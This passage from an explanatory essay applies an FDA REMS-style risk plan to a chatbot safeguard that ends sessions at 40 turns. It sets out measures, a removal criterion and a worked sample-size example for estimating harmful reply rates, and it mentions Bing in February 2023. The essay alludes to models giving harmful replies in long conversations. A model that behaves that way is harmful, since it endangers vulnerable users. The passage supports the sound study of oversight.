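| Goal | Reduce serious self-harm among users by 30% | Partly: it can name the harm but probably doesn't know the current rate |
| Restricted element | Each session ends after 40 turns, and a short note about any suicidal thoughts passes to the next one | Yes |
| Process measure | At least 99% of sessions that reach turn 40 end there | Yes, from its own logs |
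| Outcome measure | Hospital visits for self-harm per million users a month, compared with a random group without the cap | No: it would need users' health records |
| Assessment date | Every three months, and whenever the model changes | Yes |
| Removal criterion | Without the cap, harmful replies are about as rare after turn 40 as before it, and hospital visits do not rise | Partly: it can check the replies but not the hospital visits |

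The provider can test the first half of the removal criterion with a fairly small sample. Suppose 0.2% of replies in the first 40 turns are harmful, and the provider decides in advance to accept no more than 0.3% after that. It lets a random group of users continue past the cap and checks one later reply from each of 20,000 conversations. If 40 of those replies are harmful, the rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14% to 0.27%. The model passes because the whole interval is below 0.3%. If the provider had checked only 2,000 replies and found four harmful ones, the interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.51%, and the provider would have to keep the cap.

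The outcome is much harder to measure. Even with the health records, the provider might need millions of users to detect a 30% reduction. If it measured harmful replies instead, it would have to change the goal to match. Many REMS assessment plans have the same gap.

The assessments should also cover the burden on users, as the FDA's reviews of REMS programmes do. If most of the people the cap interrupts are writing fiction or looking for company on a bad night, the provider might raise the cap or apply it only to conversations that show signs of delusion.

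Microsoft could have carried out most of this plan for Bing in February 2023. No regulator would check a voluntary plan, so the provider would decide whether it had met its own criterion for removing the cap. If it published the criterion before the cap began, outsiders could at least see whether the criterion had changed.
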